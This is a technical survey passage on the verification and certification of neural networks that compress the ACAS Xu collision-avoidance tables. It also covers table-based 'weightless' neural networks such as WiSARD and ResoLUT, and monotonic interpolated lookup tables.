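Boniol and colleagues compared five of these networks with the tables, state by state. Where the table's entry was "clear of conflict", the networks agreed 92–99% of the time. Where the entry was a turn, which is when the system is needed, they agreed only 57–70% of the time. An overall average would hide this difference. If 95 entries in 100 are "clear of conflict" and a network matches 98% of those and 58% of the rest, its average agreement is 96%. Part of the disagreement may come from different editions of the table, since the networks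 were built for nine values of τ and the tables in this comparison have ten.

### Searching backwards from a collision

*Reluplex* notes that even 1.5 million simulated encounters cannot prove that a network has no faulty behaviour, because its inputs vary continuously. The paper introduced a program, also called Reluplex, that searches a region of inputs and either finds an input that produces a forbidden output or proves that none exists. The program could prove, for example, that a network always commands a turn when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

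A proof of this kind covers one decision at a time, so it does not establish that the aircraft will miss each other. Each advisory changes the ownship's path, and the network receives the new position a second later. A series of turns that each look reasonable could still end in a collision. Closed-loop verification checks the whole cycle of decisions and movements.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to verify the closed loop for all speeds and directions the 45 networks were meant to handle. They assumed perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and an ownship that keeps its speed constant and follows every command exactly and immediately. Real conditions would be harder, so the system should at least be safe under these favourable assumptions.

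Bak and Tran also rounded the positions, headings and speeds to a grid before passing them to the networks. *Verifying Low dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) had introduced rounding to check single decisions, and Bak and Tran extended it to the closed loop. A network with rounded inputs gives the same advisory everywhere in a grid cell, so a program can find out what the network does there by running it once, without analysing its weights.

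The search started from the collisions. Bak and Tran counted a near mid-air collision whenever the aircraft were less than 500 feet apart horizontally with τ at zero. They divided these states into

4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200 partitions.

The factors are four position squares, 11 ownship speed bands, 12 intruder speed bands, 240 headings, five previous advisories, and two vertical cases (the aircraft stay at the same height or converge in height).

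For each partition, the program works out where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. If the ownship has just made a strong left turn, for instance, the laws of motion fix its earlier position. The program then runs the networks on every grid cell that overlaps the earlier states and discards those where the networks would not have commanded a strong left turn. It repeats this for each earlier second. If no earlier states remain, the networks can't steer the aircraft into that partition. If the search reaches a separation of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, it has found a complete route from ordinary flight to a collision.

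The search usually found such a route in less than a minute. To check whether rounding had caused the collisions, Bak and Tran replayed the routes on the original networks without rounding, and collisions still occurred. In one encounter, the ownship was already moving clear of a fast intruder overtaking it, but the system turned it back into the intruder's path. In another, which lasted 159 seconds, the command switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder passed from −180 to +180 degrees. These angles represent the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

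Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried again with the ownship limited to speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. Using a finer grid, they checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and proved that the rounded system was safe at every permitted intruder speed. The proof failed for ownship speeds of 950 to 1,000 feet per second, and they found a collision with the original networks when the ownship flew at 964.1 feet per second.

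This proof applies only to the system with rounding, not to the original networks. It also checks the separation only once a second. Two aircraft meeting head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran say that enlarging the sets of states would extend the analysis to continuous time.

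To test how much random simulation would have revealed, they also ran 150 million simulations of aircraft at the same height and another 150 million of aircraft converging in height, drawing speeds and directions evenly from the whole permitted range. At the same height, each batch of 1.5 million simulations found about 17 collisions. The fastest ownship in any of these collisions flew at 452.3 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision at 881.6. With converging heights, a batch found 0.07 collisions on average, or about seven in all 150 million runs. None involved an ownship faster than 343 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision at 964.1. An engineer relying on these simulations might have concluded that collisions stop at a much lower ownship speed than they actually do.

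Bak and Tran write that a system with a rounding layer "behaves like a large lookup table". Rounding leaves finitely many distinct inputs, and each always produces the same advisory, so one could in principle list every result. At Bak and Tran's coarser grid, the list would have roughly 1.5 billion rows for each network, far more than the table the networks were meant to compress. But the list doesn't need to be stored, because the network can compute any row on demand and the backward search looks up only the rows it needs.

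The rounded network has a finite set of cases, like a table, so every case can be checked whatever the network's size or design. But an engineer who finds a bad output can't correct it alone, as they could in a table. They have to retrain the network, which may change other outputs.

### A network with the table as its fallback

Engineers can correct individual cases if they keep part of the original table. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour and colleagues (2021) proposed a hybrid in which networks give most of the advice and stored entries, which they call a safety net, take over wherever the networks might depart from the table.

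A network can be checked against the table by dividing the space of possible inputs into boxes whose corners are points in the table. The network passes in a box if every advisory it could give there matches the table's advisory at one or more corners. If the table gives "strong left" at every corner, the network must give "strong left" throughout the box. If the table gives "strong left" at some corners and "weak left" at the others, the network may give either anywhere inside.

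A fast program called DeepPoly tries to prove this first. It calculates a range that is sure to contain all the network's outputs for the box, and if the range allows only permitted advisories, the box passes. The range may be wider than necessary, so a box can fail this check even if the network would give only permitted advisories there. Damour and colleagues pass the undecided boxes to two slower, exact solvers, Reluplex and Planet. For the three network designs they compared, DeepPoly took about 15 minutes and the exact solvers took 48 to 63 hours. In flight, a checking module looks up whether the current situation falls inside a failed box. If so, the system uses the table's entry; otherwise, it runs the network.

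The demonstration covered 304,000 boxes, with both aircraft at the same height, the ownship flying at 438 feet per second and the intruder at 414. Damour and colleagues chose these speeds because they are usually the worst case, but that does not guarantee the result at other speeds. The table stores 12 speeds for each aircraft, giving 11 intervals each and 121 pairs of intervals. Covering every pair would take 121 times as many boxes, about 36.8 million. If the exact solvers' time grew in proportion, 48 hours would become about eight months on the same equipment.

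The number of failed boxes depended heavily on the network. Damour and colleagues used 24 bytes to store the boundaries of each box. They needed 974 kB for the failures of the earlier published networks, or about 40,000 boxes, but only 4.1 kB and 4.0 kB for two designs of their own, or roughly 170 boxes each. Christensen and colleagues give larger figures for the stored entries of the same two designs, 162 kB and 39 kB. Boniol and colleagues cite a total of about 65 MB for networks with a safety net when one of the table's parameters is fixed. All of these are much smaller than the full table, but none covers its full range.

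The guarantee is also a little weaker than exact agreement with the table. In 87% of the boxes, all the corners have the same advisory, so a network that passes must match the table. In the others, it may give the advisory of a more distant corner, while the original table would have used the nearest.

Christensen and colleagues tested the same design on HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems for horizontal and vertical avoidance. They ran each trained network on every point in the table and stored the points it got wrong, rather than proving agreement box by box. HCAS has 40 networks with 53,792 points each, and VCAS has nine with about 4 million each. They trained and tested on the same data because the aim was to memorise a complete list of cases. This would normally be a serious mistake, since it cannot show whether a network generalises.

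Christensen and colleagues' best designs had three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 units and got at least 97% of the points right. Including the stored corrections, the system was nearly 1,000 times smaller than the table for HCAS and more than ten times smaller for VCAS. The horizontal networks made proportionally more errors. Christensen and colleagues suspect this is partly because angles jump between −180 and +180 degrees, and they suggest replacing each angle with its sine and cosine, which do not jump. The same jump occurred shortly before one of the collisions reported by Bak and Tran.

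This method guarantees the right advisory at every table point, but real situations usually fall between points, where the network could give different advice. The guarantee still holds in flight if the system first rounds the situation to the nearest table point, as it does when reading the original table. Damour and colleagues' boxes cover the space between points without rounding, but they need the slow proofs. Christensen and colleagues also trained their better networks on only the winning advisory, so those networks don't provide the costs needed to average over uncertain sensor readings. The tables for the full ACAS X specifications are up to 10,000 times larger than theirs, and the study does not establish how well the method would work at that size.

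### Shrinking the table without changing it

Boniol and colleagues compress the table without neural networks, using a binary decision diagram, which is a chain of yes-or-no tests on the bits of the key. For the rule "x and y are both true, or y and z are both true", a diagram can test y first and return "false" immediately if y is false. If y is true, it tests x, and it tests z only if x is false. These three tests replace a table of eight rows and give identical answers.

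The diagram saves space by merging parts that lead to the same answers. Many parts can be merged because large regions of the ACAS Xu table contain the same advisory. The diagram's size also depends on the order of the questions. For the table used after a strong right turn, reordering the questions reduced the diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

The diagrams take between 1.8 and 2.8 MB for each 944 MB table. Boniol and colleagues checked the program against every table entry and found no differences. Much of the reduction comes from dropping the costs. A plain list of the 90 million winning advisories, at three bits each, would take only about 34 MB, and the diagrams reduce that by a further factor of 12 to 19. Without the costs, the system can handle only one intruder, because ACAS Xu handles several by combining the costs of each advisory across all of them. Adding the costs back would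 make the diagrams considerably larger.

This result weakens the argument for a network when there is only one intruder. The five diagrams together take about 12 MB, compared with 2.4 MB for the networks, but they need no safety net and fit easily in a computer with 512 MB of memory. They were also faster on average on every processor where Boniol and colleagues compared the two. A network that reproduces the costs could still be useful with several intruders or uncertain sensors, if someone could show that its costs were accurate enough.

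### Whether the table itself is safe

Exact agreement with a table guarantees safe advice only if the table's advice is safe. Damour and colleagues treat the table as part of the official requirements, so a system that matches it has met its specification. This is a reasonable division of work, but every exact copy would reproduce any error in the table, just as the Pentium returned the wrong digits stored in its division table.

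No table can prevent every collision, because every advisory may fail if two aircraft are already too close to turn away or if a faster intruder deliberately pursues the aircraft using the table. Engineers therefore evaluated ACAS Xu mostly by how much it reduced the risk in simulations, and they flight-tested it on a NASA drone in 2014. Even if the average risk is low, the system could still cause some collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

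In 2017, Jeannin and colleagues published a mathematical definition of where each vertical advisory is safe. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) explains the method and applies it to neural networks. Suppose an aircraft in level flight receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) or more. If it accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity, it reaches that rate after about 3.1 seconds, and after ten seconds it has climbed about 211 feet. The danger zone extends 100 feet below it, so an intruding aircraft that arrives underneath at that moment is safe if it is less than 111 feet above the first aircraft's starting height.

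An advisory can change during an encounter, so Jeannin and colleagues also defined a "safeable" advisory as one that the ownship can follow until the next decision and still avoid a collision afterwards, if necessary by climbing or descending harder or by reversing direction. If the system gives a safeable advisory whenever one exists, an intruder that starts in a safeable region will never collide with the ownship under the model's assumptions. This criterion is based on how the aircraft move, so it can reveal faults in both tables and networks.

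The 2019 study applied this approach to networks trained on VerticalCAS, a much simplified vertical system. It divided the dangerous regions into 42,032 pieces and used Reluplex to search each piece for an input where the network gave an unsafeable advisory although a safeable one existed. It found such an input in 3,957 of the pieces, about 9%. Some of these cases may be harmless, because the study had slightly enlarged the dangerous regions to give them straight edges. It did not test the VerticalCAS table the same way, so its results don't show how many of the faults came from the table and how many from the compression.

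VerticalCAS provides a clear example of an undesirable table entry. When a collision is imminent and unavoidable, the computed policy tends to advise "clear of conflict" because the calculation penalizes alerts and an alert can no longer help. A pilot would hardly accept this advice, so the designers overrode the table by using its advice for τ = 6 seconds whenever τ was smaller.

Boniol and colleagues found discrepancies in the ACAS Xu tables. They used their diagrams to check ten properties that the Reluplex researchers had proposed and had proved for some of the networks. Four of the ten failed in at least one of the five tables, and the counterexamples were real table entries. Any network for which one of these four had been proved must therefore either differ from the table somewhere or cover a part of it where the property holds. The properties describe what experts expect the system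 to advise, so a failure means that either the table or the experts' expectation is wrong for those situations, but not necessarily that the advice could lead to a collision.

Bak and Tran searched only the networks, so their results similarly do not establish whether the original table would have steered the ownship into the same collisions. The backward search needs only the advisory for each grid cell, so in principle someone could run it on the table too.

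Some newer work tries to prove safety directly, without treating the table as the standard. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer reuse existing proofs about which actions keep a physical system safe, and check that a network stays within those actions. Such a proof can cover an unlimited period of time, but its guarantee depends on how well the model of the aircraft's motion matches real flight.

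### Certification rules for learned components

Aircraft makers must show regulators that safety-critical software meets its requirements, and the established standards assume that engineers can trace each piece of code to a requirement. Nobody can trace the individual weights of a neural network this way. In 2019, the European standards body EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE International set up a joint committee, known as WG-114 in Europe and G-34 in the United States, to deal with the problem. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) sets out what a new standard would have to provide.

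The committee's planned standard is called both ED-324 and ARP6983. According to SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), its first issue is to cover only models that are trained in advance on labelled examples and do not keep learning in service. It also goes no higher than development assurance level C, so it cannot be used for a component whose safety assessment calls for level A or B. The levels run from A, for components whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those with no effect on safety. This limit could exclude a network that gives collision-avoidance advice, since Christensen and colleagues note that a wrong advisory could be catastrophic.

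The standard, ED-324, is late. A first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments to resolve, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited further comments that August. At the time, the committee hoped to publish in June 2026. That month, EUROCAE's annual report (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development, and its *WG-114* page now describes the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting documents, including one on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), are due in mid-2027.

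The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been writing its own guidance in parallel. It released a third version of its concept paper on AI for consultation, with comments due by 10 July 2026. This version extends the earlier guidance to reinforcement learning and to symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules.

Christensen and colleagues argue that a network with a table fallback would meet several of EASA's objectives by construction. Developers normally have to estimate how a network will perform on cases they have not tested. With a complete table, they can test every stored case and correct every error, so they don't need to estimate performance on the grid. The argument applies only where such a table already exists. Developers of a network that recognises runways in camera images have no complete list of correct answers to fall back on and can't enumerate the images it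 will receive.

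## Image recognisers built from many small tables

Even a tiny black-and-white camera image has too many possible values for a table to have an entry for each, but eight of its pixels can form only 256 patterns. The n-tuple method, which *Homomorphic WiSARDs* (2024) dates to 1959, recognises images with many tables of this size, each connected to its own small group of pixels. The best-known version is WiSARD (Wilkie, Stonham and Aleksander's Recognition Device), a machine introduced in 1981 and sold from 1984, according to *Weightless Neural Networks for Efficient Edge Inference* (Susskind, Arora and colleagues, 2022). Researchers call such systems weightless neural networks because they store table entries instead of numerical weights.

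### How WiSARD counts matches

WiSARD has a separate set of tables for each class of image, such as the digits one and seven. The designer divides the pixels at random into groups of n, usually with the same grouping for every class. The pixels in a group, read as 0s and 1s, form an address in a table of 2^n cells, which all start at 0. To train on a seven, the program writes a 1 at each group's address in the tables for sevens. To classify a new image, it counts the addressed cells that hold a 1 in each class's tables and chooses the class with the highest count.

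Suppose each image is 3 by 3 pixels, numbered 1 to 9 row by row. Table A reads pixels 2, 4 and 9, table B reads 1, 5 and 6, and table C reads 3, 7 and 8. Each class has two training images.

| Image | Black pixels | Address in A | Address in B | Address in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain one (training) | 2, 5, 8 | 100 | 010 | 001 |
| One with a flag and a foot (training) | 1, 2, 5, 7, 8, 9 | 101 | 110 | 011 |
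| Seven with an upright stem (training) | 1, 2, 3, 6, 9 | 101 | 101 | 100 |
| Seven with a slanting stem (training) | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| One with a flag only (new) | 1, 2, 5, 8 | 100 | 110 | 001 |

The new image scores 3 in the tables for ones and 2 in the tables for sevens, so WiSARD classifies it as a one. It differs from both stored images of a one but still gets the full score, because its addresses in A and C match the plain one and its address in B matches the one with a flag. A plain one with a stray black speck at pixel 6 would match no entry in B, but it would still be classified as a one, by 2 to 1. A single table covering all nine pixels would have no entry for either of these images.

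A training image always gets the full score for its own class, because training wrote a 1 in every cell the image addresses. The correct answer still isn't guaranteed, because another class can tie if pieces of its own training images together match the whole image.

Small groups of pixels match easily, so the machine generalises more, while large groups make it more specific and need more memory. For ten classes of 28-by-28 images, groups of eight pixels need about 31 kB of cells, and groups of 16 need about 4 MB.

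### When the tables fill up

Training can change a cell from 0 to 1 but never back to 0. If every cell in the small example held a 1, every possible image would score 3 for both classes. *TsetlinWiSARD* (2026) notes that large training sets fill most cells, so the classes get similar scores and often tie. The original WiSARD then chooses at random among the tied classes, according to *AI from concrete to abstract* (2020).

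The usual remedy for this saturation is bleaching. Each cell counts how often its pattern occurred in training and contributes to the score only if the count reaches a threshold. Suppose a pattern occurred in 900 of 6,000 images of a 1 and in two of 6,000 images of a 7. With a threshold of 10, it counts as evidence for a 1 but not for a 7. After training, Susskind and colleagues search for the single threshold that gives the best accuracy. The software library described in *wisardpkg* (2020) raises the threshold whenever classes tie and then recalculates the scores.

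Bleaching improves accuracy, but training images are no longer guaranteed the full score for their class. For example, an unusual seven in the training set may contain patterns that occurred only once, so with a threshold of 10 it would not get the full score for sevens.

### What an auditor can read back

Each marked cell corresponds to one pattern on known pixels. In the small example, the six marked cells for ones mean that an image gets the full score for a one only if pixels 2, 5 and 8 are black and pixels 3, 4 and 6 are white. The other three pixels can be either, so exactly eight images get the full score. An auditor can draw all eight, including the six that nobody stored.

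If the cells hold counts, the auditor can also reconstruct the average training image. For each pixel, they add up the counts of the cells whose addresses have a 1 at that pixel and divide by the number of training images, which gives the share of those images in which the pixel was black. They can't tell which patterns came from the same image, so they can trace an answer back to patterns but not to particular images unless the machine's keeper also records which images marked each cell.

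If the cells store counts, the program can remove a training image by subtracting 1 from every cell the image addressed. The tables are then the same as if training had never included that image. This doesn't work with one-bit cells, since another image may have marked the same cell. Subtracting counts also doesn't change the bleaching threshold, which the deleted image may have influenced.

At realistic sizes, an auditor can read all the table entries but can't list all the images they accept. Suppose a class has 98 tables with 50 marked cells each. The auditor has 4,900 patterns to read, but any combination of one pattern from each table gets the full score, and there are about 10^166 combinations. WiSARD also has no built-in miss rule, so a digit recogniser will assign a photograph of a cat to one of the ten digits unless the designer requires a minimum score.

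Some versions save memory by hashing, which makes the entries harder to read back. Susskind and colleagues' design replaces each table with a Bloom filter, a hashed structure that always recognises a stored pattern but sometimes reports a match for one that was never stored. Several patterns can share a cell in the filter, so a marked cell no longer identifies a single pattern. On nine datasets, the design made 41% fewer errors on average than earlier WiSARD-type models and took up 51% less space.

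### Chatterjee's experiments with layers of tables

WiSARD only adds up the results from its tables. In *Learning and Memorization*, Chatterjee (2018) instead fed the outputs of some tables into others to test whether a system can generalise by memorising alone. The question arose from experiments by Zhang and colleagues in 2017, in which neural networks learned a training set almost perfectly even when its labels had been shuffled at random. The networks could only have memorised those labels, so it was unclear why the same kind of network does well on new images when the labels are real.

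A table with k binary inputs has 2^k rows, one for each input pattern. Each row records how many training examples with that pattern had label 0 and how many had label 1, and the row's answer is the more common label. If the counts are equal, including when both are zero, the program picks the row's answer at random when it builds the table and keeps it.

One of Chatterjee's examples uses seven training examples of three bits each. The pattern 000 occurs three times, once labelled 0 and twice labelled 1. The pattern 001 occurs once with label 1, and 100 occurs once with label 0. The pattern 110 occurs twice, with opposite labels. The table outputs 1 for 000 and 001, 0 for 100, and a random bit for 110, so it gets five of the seven right. No function of these three bits could do better, because it must give identical inputs the same output. The table's other four rows are empty, so their outputs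 are also random. Adding input bits to a table never lowers its accuracy on the training examples, even if the extra bits are noise, but it leaves more rows empty.

Chatterjee's network uses small tables. Each table in the first layer reads k random pixels, and each table in a later layer reads the outputs of k random tables in the previous layer. Every table is trained to predict the correct label of the whole image. Training starts by counting labels for the first layer. All the training images are then run through that layer, and the resulting bits are the inputs for counting labels in the second layer. The same process repeats for each later layer. A network of three two-input tables also gets five of the seven examples right. Each of its tables has training examples in three of its four rows, compared with four of eight rows in the larger table.

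The main experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Chatterjee reduced every pixel to black or white. The network had to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, so a random guess would be right half the time. It had five layers of 1,024 tables and a single output table. With eight inputs per table, it classified 89% of the training images and 87% of the test images correctly. A run typically took less than 30 seconds.

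Individual pixels predict the label no better than a coin toss. The tables in the first layer were right 61% of the time on average, those in the second 74% and those in the fifth 88%. Tables in the same layer also became more alike with depth. The result therefore hardly depended on the random wiring, but each further layer added less.

Chatterjee then varied the number of inputs per table, and repeated the experiment with randomly shuffled training labels.

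| Inputs per table | Rows per table | Training accuracy, real labels | Test accuracy, real labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
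| 14 | 16,384 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

Two-input tables can store little about the images. A 16-input table has more rows than there are training images, so thousands of its rows must be empty. New images often land on these empty rows and get random answers. Accuracy on new images was highest, at 90%, with 12-input tables, where the network had also memorised nearly all the training images.

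With 12 inputs, the same design could also fit 82% of the random labels. Like Zhang's neural networks, it can memorise labels that follow no rule and still generalise when the labels are real. Random labels were harder to memorise, since four inputs were enough to fit 81% of the real ones. Arpit and colleagues had reported in 2017 that neural networks also fit real data more easily, which might suggest that they do more than memorise when the labels are real. Chatterjee's network only memorises and shows the same difference, so the difference alone can't show that neural networks do more. Chatterjee's result doesn't prove that neural networks only memorise, either.

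### How far the result goes

On the same task, a convolutional network (a standard neural network for images) got 98% of the test images right. Finding the most similar training image and copying its label got 97%. Chatterjee's tables got 90%, which is about five times as many errors as the convolutional network made, but better than the 87% from logistic regression, a simple statistical method. Copying from the most similar image requires a measure of distance between images, which the tables don't have. The tables' 90% slightly overstates their accuracy, because Chatterjee picked the 12-input version by its score on the test images.

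The tables did better when they had to tell apart only two digits. With the best table size, they got more than 98% right on 31 of the 45 possible pairs, and 95% on the hardest pair, 4 and 9. They did much worse on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. When Chatterjee split the ten kinds into two groups of five, the tables got 63% of the test images right, the same as copying the label of the nearest training image, and the convolutional network got 71%. For individual pairs, the tables' accuracy ranged from 61% for cats and dogs to 85% for frogs and ships.

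All of these tasks had two possible answers. Chatterjee also reduced every colour channel to one bit, which makes the photographs difficult even for people to recognise, so the convolutional network's 71% is a poor guide to how well such networks can do with full-colour images.

The networks' generalisation has also been measured but not proved. A standard theorem limits the gap between training and test accuracy to 0.34 for two-input tables, where the measured gap was zero. The limit doubles with every two extra inputs, so at six inputs it exceeds 1, the largest possible gap, and is uninformative. Chatterjee notes that some networks of two-input tables don't generalise, and does not explain why these do.

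Adding layers makes it harder to trace an answer back to its source. A cell in the first layer represents a pattern of eight pixels, which an auditor can draw. A cell in the second layer represents a pattern of eight answers from the first, and by the output table, the pixels behind a cell are almost impossible to describe. With eight inputs, the output table has only 256 rows for 60,000 training images, an average of about 234 per row. An auditor could list the training images that share a row with a new image, but they may have nothing visible in common.

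Edits are also less local, because each table feeds about eight tables in the next layer. Changing one cell in the first layer can change addresses throughout the rest of the network. For the same reason, subtracting 1 from a few counts is not enough to delete a training image. The deletion might reverse a majority in the first layer and send other training images to different rows in the second. The safe option is to retrain the network without the image, which is practical because a run takes 30 seconds.

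### Training tables as neural networks

Chatterjee trained every table to predict the final label, whereas the middle layers of an ordinary neural network can learn useful intermediate steps. Researchers have since trained tables to learn such steps too. *Learning with Differentiable Algorithms* (2022) points out that a logic gate, such as AND or OR, is a lookup table with two inputs. Such a table has four rows, so only 16 gates are possible. During training, each position in the network holds a weighted mixture of all 16, and the weights can be adjusted gradually. At the end, a single gate replaces each mixture.

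Listing every function a table could represent becomes impossible with larger tables, since a table with six inputs has 64 rows and could represent 2^64 functions. *Differentiable Weightless Neural Networks* (Bacellar, Susskind and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that instead stores one adjustable number per row and uses its sign as the table's output for that row. To estimate the effect of an input bit, the method compares the rows where that bit is 1 with those where it is 0, giving more weight to rows that closely resemble the current input. It also learns which inputs to connect to each table.

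Bacellar and colleagues ran their networks on an FPGA, a configurable chip whose circuits are small lookup tables. On all ten MNIST digits, one version reached 97.8% accuracy and used 2.5 billionths of a joule per image. A network with one-bit weights reached 98.4% on the same chip but used about 2,000 times as much energy. On CIFAR-10 with all ten classes, the tables reached 57%, compared with 80% for a convolutional network with one-bit weights. Bacellar and colleagues also found that even very small networks of tables sometimes memorised their training data perfectly. They added a penalty that encourages rows with similar addresses to give the same answer, so that a row that no training example reached takes its answer from its neighbours instead of from chance.

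Deep networks of tables were still hard to train. *WARP Logic Neural Networks* (2026) argues that Bacellar's method is unstable in deep networks because it estimates each input's effect inexactly. In *ResoLUT*, Fojcik, Mikalauskas and colleagues (2026) give a more general explanation. Each layer of tables passes on only bits and discards part of its input, and the training signal fades before it reaches the early layers.

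ResoLUT starts from an ordinary trained network and replaces its layers one by one with layers of tables. Each new layer is trained to reproduce the output of the layer it replaces. The basic unit of a new layer is a tree of five four-input tables that reads 16 bits in total. The program counts how many trees output a 1 and adds this count, as a whole number, to a running total that passes from layer to layer. The total preserves finer distinctions than a single bit could, but it requires some arithmetic between lookups.

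This has largely closed the gap on CIFAR-10, where ResoLUT classifies 95.66% of test images correctly, compared with 86.3% for the best logic network trained from scratch. ResoLUT reaches 78.87% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 53.69% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, with images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. The conversion still reduces accuracy, by 3.2 percentage points for a 32-layer network on CIFAR-100, and the loss grows with depth. A compact version on a single FPGA classified 189,000 CIFAR-10 images per second with 90% accuracy.

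*Differentiable Weightless Controllers* (2025) extends table-based networks beyond image recognition by applying Bacellar's method to continuous control, where the network outputs an adjustable quantity instead of a class.

### Verifying networks made of tables

An auditor can read any single table in these networks, but reading all of them would explain little. One of the smaller ResoLUT networks has about 29 million table bits, and what most of them mean depends on earlier layers. The tables offer some protection against damage, because a flipped bit changes one row of one table. In an ordinary network, a flipped bit can turn a small weight into an enormous one that affects every input. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) reports that lookup-based networks are extremely resilient to such flips.

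The larger benefit for auditors is that programs can analyse the tables exactly. A network whose signals are all ones and zeros translates directly into a logical formula. A SAT solver, which searches for values that make a formula true, can then check the network for forbidden outputs, much as Reluplex did for the aircraft networks.

In *Truth Table Net*, Benamira, Peyrin and colleagues build an image recogniser from small filters, which they train as neural networks but limit to at most 16 input bits each. After training, a program runs each filter on all its possible inputs, at most 65,536, and records the results in a table that is exactly equivalent to the filter. *Neural Network-Based Rule Models With Truth Tables* (2023) converts the same kind of network into a set of written rules that gives the same answers as the whole model. Reviewers can therefore read the actual decision procedure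 instead of an approximate explanation, though there may be a great many rules.

Benamira and colleagues used SAT solvers to check whether any small change to an image could alter the recogniser's answer. This took about 10 milliseconds per image. A leading verification program took about 100 seconds, but it was checking ordinary networks, not this recogniser. The recogniser is less accurate than the best image recognisers, reaching 71% on CIFAR-10 and 41% on ImageNet. Each proof covers only one image and small changes to it.

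Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, proved properties that hold for all inputs. Their networks used seven to 16 attributes to make predictions about people, such as whether somebody's income is high. The fairness test compares two people who differ only in, for example, ethnicity. If the network's confidence in its answer for one of them exceeds a threshold, it must give the other the same answer. Confidence is the winning class's share of all the ones in the output layer. A program searches for the lowest threshold at which the solver can prove this for every possible pair.

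Kresse and colleagues found such thresholds for nearly all their networks, which had three layers of 50 to 300 gates. They also checked that some input reaches each threshold, because a threshold that no input reaches guarantees nothing. A related test on income data required the answer to stay the same after small changes to numerical attributes such as age. When the test allowed changes of four or five steps, the network met the requirement only at confidence levels that no input could produce, so the guarantee was empty there. The fairness proofs vary only the sensitive attribute, so a network can pass and still disadvantage a group through some other attribute that is more common in that group.

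Although these networks are far smaller than the image recognisers, most of the credit-application networks with more than 100 gates per layer exceeded the eight-hour time limit. Kresse and colleagues leave complex images to future work. ResoLUT is more accurate than their networks and Benamira's, but Fojcik and colleagues list contributions only to accuracy and hardware, not to verification.

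## Interpolated tables that keep a required trend

The tables in WiSARD and ResoLUT take only ones and zeros as input. For quantities that vary continuously, such as income or temperature, a designer can store output values at the points of a coarse grid and interpolate between them. Colour printers have long used such tables to convert colours. Machine-learning researchers call the grid a lattice and train the stored values so that the interpolated outputs fit a set of examples.

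### Averaging the corners

Suppose a lender scores loan applicants by income, x, and repayment record, y, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The smallest possible table stores one score for each corner of this square:

f(0,0) = 0.1, f(1,0) = 0.4, f(0,1) = 0.5, f(1,1) = 0.9

For any other applicant, the program takes a weighted average of the four corners. Each corner's weight is the product of two factors. The income factor is x for corners at x = 1 and 1 − x for corners at x = 0, and the repayment factor works the same way with y. For an applicant at (0.5, 0.25), the two corners with y = 0 each get a weight of 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, and the two with y = 1 each get 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. The score is

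0.375 × 0.1 + 0.375 × 0.4 + 0.125 × 0.5 + 0.125 × 0.9 = 0.3625.

On a larger grid, the program finds the cell that contains the input and averages that cell's corners.

The score always stays between 0.1 and 0.9. No weight is negative, because x and y lie between 0 and 1. The weights add up to [(1 − x) + x] × [(1 − y) + y] = 1. Replacing all four corner values with the largest, 0.9, can't lower the average, because no weight is negative. The new average is exactly 0.9, because the weights add up to 1, so the original score is at most 0.9. The same argument with the smallest value shows that the score is at least 0.1.

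The proof doesn't depend on the training examples, so the bound also holds for applicants unlike any the lender has seen. An auditor can find the limits of a whole table by finding its smallest and largest entries. If a table of interest rates contains nothing above 12%, the lender's program can't quote anyone 15%. The bound holds only for inputs inside the grid, so the program must move any input beyond the edge back to the edge.

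### Keeping the corners in order

The lender may also require that a higher income never lowers the score when the repayment record stays the same. A function with this property is monotonic in income. For the four corners above, the score rises with income at the rate

(1 − y) × (0.4 − 0.1) + y × (0.9 − 0.5).

Both differences are positive, so the rate is positive for every y. If the last corner held 0.45 instead of 0.9, the second difference would be −0.05, and a higher income would lower the score of anyone with a repayment record above about 0.86.

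*Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (Gupta, Cotter and colleagues, 2015) proves that this works for any number of inputs. The output never falls as an input rises if and only if each stored value is at least as high as the one at the next lower grid point for that input. The result extends to grids with many cells because the output doesn't jump at the boundaries between them. With two grid points for each of 12 inputs, checking every trend takes 24,576 comparisons, which a computer can do in almost no time. For most other flexible functions, including ordinary neural networks, checking that a trend holds everywhere is a hard problem.

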